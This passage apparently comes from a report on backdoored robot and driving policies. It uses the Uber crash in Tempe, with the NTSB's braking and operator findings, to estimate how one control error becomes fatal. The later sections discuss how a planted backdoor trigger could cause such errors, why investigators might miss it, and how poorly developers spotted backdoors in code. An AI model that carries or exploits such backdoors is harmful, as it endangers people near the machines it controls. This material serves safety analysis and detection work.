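Removing the pause alone would have reduced the car's energy at impact by only about a fifth, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Braking took 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left before impact. After the pause, even immediate braking at 9 m/s² would have lowered the impact speed only to about 16 m/s. During the pause, the car therefore went from the edge of the tube of unavoidable collisions to far inside it.

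Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake might have prevented the collision, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, and its system started braking 1.4 s before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations because the slower car gave the pedestrian time to get clear, and it reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in the other three. The table leaves out this extra time, so it probably understates what early braking could have done.

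Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. However, the NTSB also cites a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, which used the same model of car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber replayed the sensor data through a later version of its software and told the NTSB that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own assessment, but the braking required at that point was less than 3 m/s², well within the car's ability.

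An operator was also there to correct the software's errors. She looked down towards her phone about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 s before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The software's alert came too late for anyone to react. Volvo's collision warning would have sounded 2.5 s before impact, which is the average driver reaction time cited by Liu and colleagues.

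### What happened after the impact

The car may have continued to harm the pedestrian after the first contact. The impact pushed her under the car, which carried her along. The operator began to brake 0.7 s after the impact, at 16.5 m/s. The pedestrian came to rest 23 m from the point of impact, and the car stopped after 58 m. Braking at 9 m/s² from the moment of impact would have stopped it in 17 m.

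Data from a seat-belt tensioner indicate that the car made contact with her again about 1.7 s after the first impact. With full braking from the start, it would have slowed to about 2 m/s by then. We can't tell from the data how much of the injury the second contact caused, so we don't know whether better braking after the collision would have saved her life.

Simulated experiments rarely cover what happens after a collision. In Huang and colleagues' training software, for example, a run ends as soon as the robot hits something, so the policy never learns what to do next. A return to normal actions looks like the start of recovery when nothing has been hit, but if such a policy went straight back to normal driving after a collision, it could drag a person trapped under the machine and injure them further.

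### Braking when nothing is there

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because unnecessary braking can also cause a collision if the driver behind reacts too slowly. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 10 m apart, and the front one needlessly brakes at 7 m/s² for one second. It slows to 13 m/s, and the gap shrinks to 6.5 m. If the driver behind starts braking equally hard at that moment, the cars don't touch. If the front car stays at 13 m/s and the driver behind needs 2.5 s to react, they collide 1.9 s after the front car started braking.

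Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB's summary doesn't include how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking by the test car.

After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (11 m/s). At that speed, a car needs only about a third of the stopping distance that the car in Tempe needed, so the software had more time to confirm a hazard before it had to brake.

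### From one crash to a risk

The Tempe crash shows that a control error lasting about a second can contribute to a death when a car is travelling at 20 m/s, but not how often such errors do. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, but to estimate the risk we'd need to know how often the software paused braking for a second without causing harm. Investigators who start from a crash have no reason to count those harmless pauses. One death would suggest a risk of 10% per pause if there had been ten pauses in total, but 0.01% if there had been 10,000.

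Even a known rate wouldn't apply to a backdoor. The traffic and the software's own weaknesses determined when the Tempe error occurred. A backdoor's errors occur wherever the attacker has placed the trigger or something similar happens to appear, and those situations could be more or less dangerous than average.

Other failures also had to occur for the error to become fatal. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving software. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight. If Volvo's emergency brake had been switched on or the operator had been attentive, the same pause might have caused only a sudden stop. The death rate from a given control error therefore depends heavily on the safeguards around the policy.

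Neither the NTSB's reports on Tempe nor the three studies describe a case, outside a test, of an accident in which a backdoor controlled the machine. This is only weak evidence that no such accident has happened, because an ordinary investigation could miss the backdoor. Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and a backdoored network would probably report none either. In Tempe, investigators could trace the error step by step because the software recorded how it classified the pedestrian and where it expected her to go. A single network that turns images into steering commands may leave a record of only the images and the commands. Those records would show that the car turned the wrong way, but not whether a backdoor or a gap in training caused it.

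Investigators could edit a suspicious object out of the recorded images and replay them through the network, much as Uber replayed its sensor data. If the wrong command disappeared, that would suggest the object had caused it. But a clean network can also react badly to something unfamiliar, as one did to the meaningless word in the SmolVLA trials, so investigators would need to run the same test on a clean copy. They would also have to suspect the right object before they could run either test.

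Planted defects are hard to find even in readable code, and a neural network's weights can't be read the way code can. Liu and colleagues gave five Python developers 20 backdoored programs from an image-analysis task. None noticed anything suspicious while the contents of the defective function were hidden. When they could see all the code, they detected 65% of the backdoors and took an average of 15.4 minutes per check.
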